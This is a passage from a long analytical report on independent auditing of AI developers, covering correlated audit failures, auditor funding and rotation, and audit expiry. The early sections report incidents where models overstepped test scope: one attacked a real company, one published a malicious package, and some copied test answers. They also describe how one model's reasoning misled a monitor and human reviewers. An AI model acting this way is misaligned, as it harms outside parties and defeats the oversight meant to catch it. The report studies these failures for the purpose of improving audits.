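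There is less evidence that the incidents produced misleading results, though a leak can spoil a measurement. Kimi K3's copied answers would have made the model look more skilled than it was, and OpenAI's models also took test solutions from Hugging Face. In Irregular's tests, a model that attacked a real company had stopped working on the intended target, so its score might have understated its ability.

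These incidents affected fewer than one run in 10,000, so they would barely have changed an average score. But the count leaves out other uses of the open connection. A model might also have looked up a useful technique online, which would have raised its score without harming anyone. Anyone relying on scores from those months should ask whether the developer has repeated the tests on machines without internet access.

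Anthropic's own evaluations gave false reassurance. The company says its pre-release testing did not warn it of such severe misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. It had seen milder forms and described them in the documents that accompany its models. But it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. An outside auditor who repeated Anthropic's tests would not have covered this case either.

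### When reviewers rely on what a model writes

Anthropic's first account of the incidents had a separate weakness. The models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each action, and investigators read it to learn why a model acted as it did. Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

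Anthropic later withdrew much of that conclusion, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

New kinds of evidence changed the assessment. In resampling experiments, researchers restarted the model from a point in the original record, changed the information it was given and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have had more effect.

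The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise the responses as coming from real systems. When researchers asked follow-up questions, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of the model's internal activity were consistent with these findings, but Anthropic calls that evidence weak.

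Resampling also weakened the most encouraging finding in the July account. An unreleased research model had realised that its target was real and stopped by itself, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers reran that model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases. Anthropic now says that the original stop may have been luck.

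The July conclusions had already reached other readers. In an article of August 10, Robinson repeated Anthropic's description of an operational failure and called the model that stopped "an important counterexample". This fairly summarized what Anthropic had published, but Robinson had no access to the models and could not have learned from even a careful reading that the good result was hard to repeat.

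Some automated monitors have the same weakness. Anthropic tested whether several of its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it first disclosed.

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught this behaviour reliably |
| Cyber filters from the released model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
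| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 but caught the other two |

In the Mythos 5 case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. The human reviewers in July had relied on the same text and reached a similar conclusion. An auditor who counted the reviewers and the monitor as two independent checks would have overstated the evidence.

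Anthropic ran these tests itself, on only three incidents, after it knew what had happened, so the good results for the live monitors may not hold for a new kind of incident. The reasoning monitor's failure is more informative, because Anthropic had reason to want it to succeed. That failure also bears on one of the claims that Apollo Research is to test at OpenAI, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. If Apollo relies only on monitors that read the reasoning, it could also miss subversion by a model whose reasoning gives an innocent explanation.

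### Whether a second check would have helped

| | Irregular's test environments | The models' stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What was shared | One firm's environments, used by four developers | One model's reasoning, read by staff and, in a later test, by a monitor |
| How long the fault lay hidden | About six months from the earliest known incident | About a month from the first account |
| Who found it | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed a different failure | Anthropic, in a longer investigation |
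| What would probably have missed it again | Another model tested in the same environments | Another reader of the same transcripts |
| What could reveal it | A direct test of the network, or a search of all the records | Rerunning the model with altered evidence |

The six months in the first column are a minimum, because nobody has published the date the connection was opened. The month in the second column runs from July 30 to August 31, when Anthropic first named motivated reasoning as a probable cause.

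If each developer had split its tests between Irregular and a second firm with a separate environment, fewer runs would have been exposed. But the second firm would have had no reason to discover Irregular's open connection, because it would have been testing the models, not Irregular's network. Someone had to examine Irregular's environment, and a single developer that did so and shared the result could have protected all four.

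A second opinion on the models' reasoning would have helped only if the second reviewer could run experiments. METR's independent investigation could provide such a review. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as conversations with employees, who may share confidential information. In July, Anthropic also said it was discussing giving METR access to run the relevant models. METR would need that access to repeat the resampling experiments and try changes that Anthropic did not think of.

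## Commissioning audits so that they do not fail together

Before paying for a second audit, a commissioner should check what it would share with the first. One way is to draw up a dependency table, with a row for each audit and a column for each thing that could mislead the auditor: the firm, its key staff, the test sets, the software, the model that grades the results, and the sources of access and money. If two audits have the same entry in a column, a single fault could spoil both.

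### What current auditors have in common

Published accounts fill some of these columns for the largest developers. thezvi quotes the terms of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's arrangements from a month earlier.

| Developer | Firm and staff | Subject | Source of access | Source of money |
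|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI, for agreed models and staff | Not checked |
| OpenAI | METR, staff not checked | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI, for that run | Donors |
| OpenAI | Transluce, staff not checked | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI, for selected models and documents | Not checked |
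| OpenAI | Goodfire, staff not checked | Training runs, studied through the model's internals | OpenAI | Not checked |
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic, close to an employee's access | Donors |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, staff not checked | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic, at the lowest of three tiers | Not checked |
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture), staff not checked | Model behaviour and safeguards | Anthropic, still limited in October | Anthropic |
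| Google and Meta | METR, in its pilot of early 2026 | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies | Each company | Donors |
| Meta | Apollo Research, May 2026 | Sabotage and scheming by the Muse Spark model | Meta | Not checked |

"Not checked" means that a commissioner still has to ask, not that anyone has refused to answer. The three missing columns, for test sets, software and grading models, would also say "not checked" in most rows.

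The firm column shows several documented overlaps. METR has worked with all four developers, and Apollo with OpenAI and Meta. SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra before it began reviewing Anthropic's report. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

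It is less clear whether the firms also reuse people and tests. METR's teams at OpenAI and Anthropic may share staff. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists sabotage and in-context scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal during a task, among the subjects Apollo tested for both OpenAI and Meta. If Apollo used the same scenarios each time, a weakness in them would affect its findings on both companies.

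A few details about the software and questions used in audits are public. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it a guide, written for outside assessors, to setting up Codex, the software through which the model acts. If the guide contains a mistake, every assessor who follows it will repeat that mistake. METR also received updated answers to a questionnaire from its earlier pilot (METR, 2026). Reusing the questionnaire saves work, but a question that METR forgot to ask in the pilot could be missed again.

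In the OpenAI rows, all four firms depend on OpenAI for access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases also approve the individual assessors. If OpenAI's records left out an incident, all four firms could miss it, even if their methods differed. Anthropic's evaluators have a similar problem. METR (2025) describes reviewing an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, all of which Anthropic supplied. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that some of the non-public evidence had reached METR through other collaborations. A reader who treated each METR review as entirely new evidence would count some of the evidence twice.

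A commissioner can fill in part of the table from existing disclosures. NPR reports that several evaluators answer the AEF-1 standard's questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The contract can also require answers about the test sets, software and grading models.

### Why two firms with the same tests give little protection

Suppose, as before, that each audit has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious defect. Suppose also that 8 of those 10 points come from gaps in the tests and 2 from mistakes by the firm's staff. If two firms use the same tests, the gaps affect both of them, and the chance that both miss the defect is:

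0.08 + 0.02² = 8.04 percent

If one firm runs two separate sets of tests, it is the staff's mistakes that affect both audits:

0.02 + 0.08² = 2.64 percent

| Arrangement | Chance of missing the defect |
|---|---|
| One firm, one set of tests | 10.00 percent |
| Two firms, same tests | 8.04 percent |
| One firm, two sets of tests | 2.64 percent |
| Two firms, two sets of tests | 1.00 percent |

With these figures, a commissioner who can afford only one change should buy new tests and keep the same firm. If the staff's mistakes accounted for 8 points and the tests for 2, the middle two results would swap, and it would be better to hire a second firm. The last row is the best case because it also assumes that no defect is unusually hard for everyone to find.

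Two reports from different auditors can also make readers overconfident. A bank that multiplied the two miss rates would estimate a 1 percent risk when the real figure was eight times higher. Readers of AI audits could easily make the same mistake, because some evaluators deliberately share their tools. RAND (2024) announced that Project Canary, its collaboration with METR, would share its methods and tools with the wider research community so that new organisations could enter the field more cheaply. A new organisation that uses these tools adds staff to the sector but may not add a new way of finding defects.

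### What each choice removes and costs

| Choice | Common cause it removes | What can still mislead both audits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second firm | One firm's mistakes and business ties | Shared tests; gaps in what the developer discloses | Another fee; more people who hold secrets |
| A different method | A wrong assumption behind the first method | Gaps in what the developer discloses | Results that are harder to compare |
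| Separate software | A fault in one program | Wrong criteria | Building and checking a second program |
| Private test questions | Questions that have leaked | Dangers that nobody thought to test | New questions; less repeatable results |
| Rotation | Habits and loyalties built up over years | Tools that successive firms share | Time for each new firm to learn the systems |
| Payment from a common fund | Fear of losing a client's fees | The developer's control of access | Another body to run |
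| Random assignment | The developer's choice of a lenient auditor | Weaknesses that all the candidates share | Poor matches between auditor and task |
| Inspection of auditors | Poor work that nobody checks | The inspectors' own blind spots | Experts who could otherwise be auditing |

For the claim about the weights, a second audit that uses a different method is probably the best use of money. If the first auditor traced log entries to their approvals, the second could start by scanning the developer's storage. The developer would have to allow the scan, which it may find harder to accept than showing a log.

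Different teams also tend to think of different tests. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic said no single research team could explore every productive idea for an evaluation, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI says it has asked outside laboratories to apply their own methods, and for GPT-5 it arranged assessments of long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking.

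But variety protects against a miss only when two teams examine the same danger. If each team takes a separate danger, nobody can notice if one fails. The November agreements mostly follow this pattern, with four firms on four questions. METR and Apollo come closest to checking each other, because both will look for misbehaviour during training. If the models that OpenAI selects for Apollo include one from the training run that METR is examining, OpenAI will have two methods applied to the same danger for little extra cost. A commissioner in the same position could ask for this overlap in the contract.

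Separate software can make an audit less reliable, since a new program may have more faults than one that many people have used for years. Fathom points to Inspect and HELM, two open-source frameworks for testing models, as a start on the shared tools that the field needs. Their users can report faults to one another, but a fault that nobody reports affects all of them. An auditor who can't afford a second program should at least test the first on cases with known answers.

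Private questions work best alongside a common set that lets readers compare developers. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of the dangerous requests in the common set but only 80 percent of those in the private one. The developer may have trained on the common set, or the private questions may be harder. Testing an older model that could not have been trained on either set would help to show which. If the older model refuses the same share of each, it becomes more likely that the developer trained on the common set.

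### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and NDTV reports that this concerns experts. On September 18, 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie any reward to its findings.

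Accenture appears to fall short of the condition on other business, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. An auditor whose business grows with its client's could lose more than the fee for one audit if it reports an unwelcome finding.

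METR takes no fee, but developers give it free access, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If the criticism is right, it also applies to METR's work on Anthropic's competitors, since an evaluator that favours one developer could be too hard on the others.

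Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund and that the fund, not the developer, select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources.

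Koivula and Tlaie base their warning on Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically biased findings in favour of management.

At $1 million per AAL-2 audit, even the smallest contribution would pay for about ten audits a year. The field would run out of qualified people long before the fund ran out of money. The fund could also cause audits to fail together. Koivula and Tlaie want it to approve a set of evaluation methods. They leave room for the methods to change, but in the meantime every assessor might use the same approved test and miss the same problems. The fund could reduce this risk by reserving part of each budget for methods that aren't on its list.

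A fund also does not control auditors' access, which needs separate rules. METR has proposed that developers allow private conversations with staff and timely publication, and that reports disclose limits on access. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

### Rotation and random assignment when few firms qualify

Rotation means replacing the auditor after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for assessors who work with a single AI company, and compare it to existing obligations for companies listed in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's evaluators have not changed much. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR and Apollo among the outside testers it had used, and both signed the November 2026 agreements.

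A new firm may notice what its predecessor had stopped questioning, such as a list of storage locations that leaves out the research cluster. But it needs time to learn how the developer works. METR spent 11 weeks studying the speed of Anthropic's AI development, and its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If METR and Apollo merely swapped clients, each would bring its old tests to its new client. The outgoing firm should therefore hand over its records of where it looked, but only after the new firm has made its own list of where to look.

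Random assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, so audit firms have less reason to be lenient to win work. It can also spread developers across firms. Suppose six developers each have a serious defect, and each firm independently has a 10 percent chance of a fault that makes it miss the defect at every developer it audits.

| Arrangement | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss | Chance of missing all six |
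|---|---|---|---|
| One firm audits all six | 0.6 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Two firms audit three each | 0.6 | 19 percent | 1 percent |
| Three firms audit two each | 0.6 | 27 percent | 0.1 percent |

Every row has six audits, so spreading them across more firms adds no fees beyond the cost of setting up those firms. Spreading them makes failure at all six developers much rarer but failure at one or more of them more common, so the best row again depends on whether a single failure would do most of the damage that six would. If the three firms all use the same faulty tests, the chance of failure at all six developers returns to 10 percent.

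A random draw needs several candidates for each task, and AI auditing has few. SecureBio can judge a chapter on biological weapons but not necessarily the security of a data centre, and Goodfire specialises in the internals of models. The rules in the researchers' letter might exclude another candidate. If only one firm is left, the draw makes no difference, and a fund that required two candidates might have to admit an unqualified firm.

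A commissioner can get some of the benefit by choosing only the second checker at random. The developer keeps its experienced lead auditor, and a small team drawn from the other firms repeats a few of the lead auditor's tests, without the lead auditor knowing in advance which ones. This takes fewer people than a second full audit. It also gives the lead auditor a reason to be careful from the start, provided the team reports to the fund or the relying parties and its members aren't hoping for work from the firm they are checking.

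### Inspecting the auditors

Fathom lists licensing, shared accounting rules and oversight by a public board among the arrangements that make financial auditors' work credible, and says that governments and the profession built them over decades, often after crises. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that accreditors are needed to oversee audit firms because a firm paid by its clients will always face a perception of partiality. Shea Brown of BABL AI would build accreditation first, since clients can't tell from the outside which firms can do the work.

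Accreditation judges whether a firm is fit to start. An inspector looks at what the firm did, and could:

- pick finished audits without notice and retrace some of the evidence
- plant harmless defects and see which firms find them
- keep the dependency table for the whole market

A single developer can see only its own row of that table. But an inspector who knew that five audit firms used the same program to compare models could warn all of the firms' clients if the program failed.

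Inspectors need access to the same secrets as auditors, and most people qualified to inspect audits now work as auditors. Experts seconded from one audit firm to inspect another may be lenient if they expect leniency in return. An inspectorate that always asks for the same kind of test will also lead firms to adopt that test and drop the ones it ignores. It should therefore judge whether a method would have found planted defects and leave the choice of method to the auditor.

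Transluce assesses the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and could find a gap before an outside auditor relies on those tests. It does not inspect the other three outside firms, and thezvi notes that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### One deep audit or two shallow ones

Suppose $1 million would pay for one deep audit that misses 5 percent of serious defects, or two shallow ones that cost $500,000 and miss 15 percent each. The prices are consistent with the estimates for AAL-2 and AAL-1, but the miss rates are invented. Using the beta factor for the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both shallow audits miss a defect is:

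0.15 × β + (0.15 × (1 − β))²

| β | Both shallow audits miss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 percent | Two shallow |
| 0.1 | 3.32 percent | Two shallow |
| 0.2 | 4.44 percent | Two shallow |
| 0.25 | 5.02 percent | About equal |
| 0.5 | 8.06 percent | One deep |
| 1 | 15.00 percent | One deep |

Setting the formula equal to 5 percent gives a threshold of β ≈ 0.25, below which the pair is better. This threshold is sensitive to the miss rates. It falls to 0.08 if each shallow audit misses 20 percent and rises to 0.47 if each misses 10 percent. If each misses more than about 22 percent, the deep audit is better even if the two shallow ones are fully independent.

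The deep audit is almost certainly the better choice for the weights. Neither AAL-1 team would look inside the storage, so both would miss an unlogged copy unless somebody mentioned it. Hiring very different firms wouldn't change that, because the limits of AAL-1 itself cause both misses. Two shallow audits make more sense for a claim about how the public model responds to dangerous requests, because both teams can test the model directly with their own questions.

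The pair also depends on someone acting when either audit finds a problem. If the developer waits until both agree, it will leave a defect alone whenever at least one audit misses it. At β = 0.2, that happens 25.6 percent of the time (15 + 15 − 4.44), which is five times the deep audit's miss rate. The contract should require the developer to investigate every finding, even if the other auditor found nothing.

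The commissioner can also spend most of the money on the deep audit and keep some for a small check by another team. Suppose this raises the deep audit's miss rate from 5 to 6 percent. The check is worth having if it finds more than one in six of the defects that the main team missed. If the main team started from the access log, a search of the storage might find that many, but another reading of the same log probably wouldn't.

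### The case for using few auditors

The case for splitting the work depends on the additional firms being nearly as good as the first. If the best firm misses 10 percent of defects and the next best misses 20 percent, giving each firm three of the six developers raises the expected number of misses from 0.6 to 0.9. The chance of missing all six still falls, from 10 to 2 percent, but three developers get a worse audit. This is a serious objection to dividing the work quickly, because the field has so few experienced people.

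A single firm can also compare developers on the same terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. If a different firm had examined each company, readers couldn't easily have told whether differences in the findings came from the companies or the examiners. A firm that finds a fault at one developer can also look for it at the next, if its confidentiality agreements allow that.

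Concentration may also help an auditor negotiate. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public, while SecureBio needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several earlier METR reviews of its risk reports, so experience and trust may explain the difference as much as bargaining power does. Better terms have not always led to fuller reports. When METR published its separate study of Anthropic's speed of development in November 2026, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

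Using fewer auditors also means fewer people have access to secrets, but a single firm that works for every developer holds all of their secrets. At Anthropic, a second team as large as METR's would double the number of outsiders with METR's level of access. Much of that risk can be avoided by having the second team search storage or test the public model without seeing the training methods. For example, an auditor checking for copies of the weights in the wrong place needs file names and checksums, but doesn't need to know how the model was trained.

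Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, The Straits Times reports. Microsoft develops AI, so it has an interest in who oversees the industry, but the warning is sound if one firm designs, runs and interprets every test. The ten banks in the running example could keep one experienced lead auditor and a common set of tests for comparing developers. They could also have a second team check the one or two claims where a shared mistake would harm them most. That team would use different evidence and report directly to the banks.

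## Keeping shared evidence current and withdrawing it when it fails

An audit describes the developer during the period the auditors examined, but the ten banks may rely on the report for a year. In that time the developer may change, so that a sound conclusion about March to June no longer holds in October. That conclusion has expired, but it is still a correct record of those months. If someone instead discovers that the evidence was never sound, the auditor has to withdraw the conclusion, because it was not reliable even for March to June.

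### Which changes end a conclusion

A validity condition is a stated fact that must stay true for an audit conclusion to remain usable. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list these conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the model reaches its users. They also want it to define which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new evaluation. A material change would flag or downgrade the certification until the auditor had reviewed it. They compare this with aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval.

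For the two claims in the running example, the conditions might work as follows.

| Change at the developer | Only listed staff can copy the weights | The released model is the one the testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a retrained model | Narrowed to the older weights until the auditor confirms that the new ones have the same protection | Ended |
| Changes the filters or standing instructions | Unaffected | Narrowed: the weights match, but the tests of behaviour may no longer apply |
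| Gives the model a tool that can read the weight store | Ended | Narrowed in the same way |
| Moves the weights to another host | Ended | Unaffected if the checksums match |
| Opens an eighth storage location | Narrowed to the seven that the auditor examined | Unaffected |
| Replaces the manager who approves exceptions | Narrowed to the old manager's time until someone tests the new one's approvals | Unaffected |
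| Drops the approval step or switches off the log | Ended | Unaffected |

A narrowed conclusion may still be useless to some readers. A bank worried about theft gains little from a conclusion that covers seven of eight locations, because a thief needs only one copy.

Someone also has to be able to check each condition. If the report's only condition is "absent material changes", the developer will decide what is material. A better condition is that the public model's checksum matches the one in the report, with the auditor's software comparing them daily. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what should trigger a new certification, such as how large a gain in capability would be enough. Until it does, a commissioner should list specific events in the contract, like those in the table, and require the developer to announce them in advance.

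### How often to look again

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of review to the speed of change. They recommend a deep assessment of governance, safety culture and security practices once or twice a year, because these change slowly. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review. The public service's behaviour, its configuration and the ways people use it can change on any day, so they want automated monitoring that logs changes and raises alerts.

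If a change is equally likely on any day, a yearly review will find it after six months on average, a quarterly review after about six weeks, and a daily check after half a day. A developer that adjusts its filters every week runs 52 versions in a year, and a yearly auditor sees one of them. To check the security of the weights, an auditor could review the approval policy once a year and test the controls whenever the developer adds a site or a new set of weights. Software could continuously monitor for unusual amounts of data leaving the place where the weights are stored.

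Frequent checks help only if people act on the results. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 its system for reviewing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, flagged faulty environments faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting to every change. A short list of conditions that someone will follow up is therefore more useful than a long one.

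### Carrying evidence from one model to the next

Developers often release a new model before the audit of the last one is out of date, and how much evidence carries over depends on the claim it supports. Most evidence on access to the weight store stays useful if the new weights go into the same store under the same rules. A statistical signature identifies one model, so the auditor has to take a new signature for every release. It is harder to judge whether the results of behavioural tests carry over, because even a small update can change how a model responds.

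The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers reuse some of this work. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models.

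The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to carry out a full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. The developer need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies, such as a date, an amount of training or wider access for users. These rules cover successive assessments of a single model.

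The Code relaxes other duties for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that such a model may also be exempt from evaluation by independent outsiders. To claim this exemption, the developer must demonstrate, partly through comparable scores on standard tests, that the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply.

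The exemption saves scarce evaluators' time, which is sensible for a small update to a well-tested model. But the new model's standing then depends on whether the evaluators were right about the old one. Suppose an outside evaluation has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious defect, and the defect carries over into the developer's next three models. If the developer claims similarity each time, the chance that outsiders miss the defect in all four models stays at 10 percent. If evaluators test each model afresh and the common-cause share is β = 0.2, that chance falls to about 2 percent (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08⁴).

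Small differences can also add up. Suppose the evaluated model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, and the developer counts a new model as similar if its rate is at most two points lower. If the developer compares each new model only with the one before, the fifth successor may refuse just 88 percent. It would comply with six times as many dangerous requests as the model that outsiders evaluated. A commissioner who accepts reuse should therefore require the developer to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated in full, and should require a new outside evaluation after a set number of releases.

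The Code's recitals call for developers to compare not only the models but also the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as they can foresee them. METR (2025) has published a template for safety frameworks, free for anyone to copy, with a section on similarly safe models. The template saves developers work, but if they all adopted the same weak test of similarity, they would skip the outside evaluation in the same cases.

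To undo an inherited error, someone has to know where it entered. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic could resume training from a copy saved before this behavior began. Auditors can do something similar if each report labels its reused evidence with the original date, model and auditor. If one result proves wrong, they can find every later conclusion that depends on it.

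### A register of who relies on what

An auditor who finds a fault in the signature software must be able to find out quickly who is affected. The dependency table from the previous section shows what the audits have in common. A register of reliance adds the people who act on those audits. The entries here are invented.

| Shared item | Conclusions that used it | Who relies on them, and for what | Other evidence | What they can fall back on |
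|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature software | The released model matches the tested one, at three developers | A hospital, for summarising patient records; an insurer, for pricing | Checksums at one developer, none at the other two | The hospital's older system; a lower limit on payouts |
| Developer's list of storage locations | Only listed staff can copy the weights | Ten banks and an insurer | A second team's search of the storage | A temporary ban on copying |
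| Cloud host's audit report | Physical protection of the weights, at two developers | The same banks; another auditor | None | Moving the most sensitive weights |

No one party has all this information. The auditor knows which tools it used, the developer knows its customers, and only the hospital knows what it does with the model. Each permitted user could supply its own entry as a condition of receiving the restricted report. The auditor won't know who reads a public summary, so it also has to post corrections wherever it posted the summary.

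Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions, which an oversight body would run and update as circumstances changed. Their description does not include relying parties. A complete register that included them should stay confidential, because it would show a thief which developers depend on a faulty control.

The register has to exist before anything fails. The EU Code makes the same point about serious incidents, because by the time a developer learns of one, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost.

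### Steps when shared evidence fails

Suppose the auditor discovers that the signature software reports a match even when a model has had light retraining. It should then:

1. Find every conclusion that used the software, including those of other auditors who relied on its reports.
2. Mark each conclusion. The two developers with no other evidence have their conclusions suspended. The third keeps a narrower one, covering only the dates on which checksums also matched.
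3. Tell all the relying parties on the same day what failed, which conclusions it affects and what nobody knows yet.
4. Agree temporary limits on the riskiest uses. The hospital might have a doctor check every summary, while a shop that uses the same model to draft advertisements carries on.
5. Repeat the work by a different route, such as comparing checksums on the machines that run the public service. A corrected version of the same software might contain a related fault.
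6. Publish the outcome, including the conclusions that turned out to be right.

If the failed item is a supplier's report, the auditor should also trace the reports that exclude that supplier from their scope, because readers of those reports may have obtained the supplier's report separately.

Anthropic took roughly the middle steps in 2026, though with tests and training environments instead of audit reports. After the incidents described earlier, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models until it had set conditions for its partners, including confirming before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most training had restarted, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review. During an earlier freeze, in April, it had flagged more than 10 percent of its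 environments and reinstated each only after a repair. All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company could act quickly partly because it controlled everything it paused. An auditor has no such power over a hospital, so the contract has to include the fourth step.

### The closure of BF Borgers

A large failure of a shared auditor occurred in financial auditing. On May 3, 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) permanently barred BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, and its owner from auditing companies that file with it. According to the SEC (2024), more than 1,500 filings contained work that did not meet auditing standards. The firm had 369 clients whose filings between January 2021 and June 2023 used its work, and at least 75 percent of those filings were affected. At the owner's direction, staff had copied the previous year's working papers and changed only the dates.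 The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner paid $14 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

Inspectors had found problems long before. CPA Practice Advisor (2024) reports that the US board that oversees auditors examined 42 of the firm's audits from 2012 to 2022 and found deficiencies in 39. A client that followed those results could have arranged for another auditor years earlier.

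The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) explains that clients had to report the auditor's departure within four business days and hire a new one. New filings could not use BF Borgers's audits, so any new annual report needed a fresh audit of every year it presented, including years the firm had already covered. Reports filed before the closure did not necessarily need amending solely because of the order, but each company had to consider whether its own did.

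Finding a replacement took anywhere from a day to several months. Trump Media & Technology Group appointed a new auditor on May 4, Accounting Today reported. Other companies could not meet the deadline for their next quarterly reports, and on May 20 the SEC (2024) extended the usual grace period from 5 days to 30, noting the "finite number of qualified replacement accountants". By the end of June, former BF Borgers clients had signed 125 new engagements, according to Accounting Today's *Collapse of BF Borgers unleashes flood of new SEC audit clients*. Keohane (2024), in *Auditor changes roundup*, counted 47 firms that had taken at least one, but wrote at the end of September that many clients were still looking. These figures count appointments, and the new auditors still had to complete the audits.

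Some former BF Borgers clients may have had to change auditors twice. Nine went to Olayinka Oyebola & Co. during 2024, according to Accounting Today's *Bush & Associates, KPMG take top spots for new SEC clients*. The SEC (2024) charged that firm in September 2024 with helping another company conceal fake audit reports, and suspended it in August 2025 (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). The charges did not concern the former BF Borgers clients, and a client that signed in May could not have known of them. But when hundreds of companies need an auditor at once, they have less time to check firms and fewer to choose from.

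### When the last developer waits a year

AI developers could not spread out across 47 firms. Suppose five developers lose their auditor on the same day, only two other teams are qualified to replace it, and each audit takes a team four months. The teams finish two audits after four months and two more after eight. The fifth developer gets its report after twelve months, when a yearly audit would be due again.

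| Arrangement | Months until each of the five audits is finished |
|---|---|
| Two teams | 4, 4, 8, 8, 12 |
| Three teams | 4, 4, 4, 8, 8 |
| Five teams | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Two teams that first spend two weeks on a narrow check of each developer | 5, 5.5, 9, 9.5, 13 |

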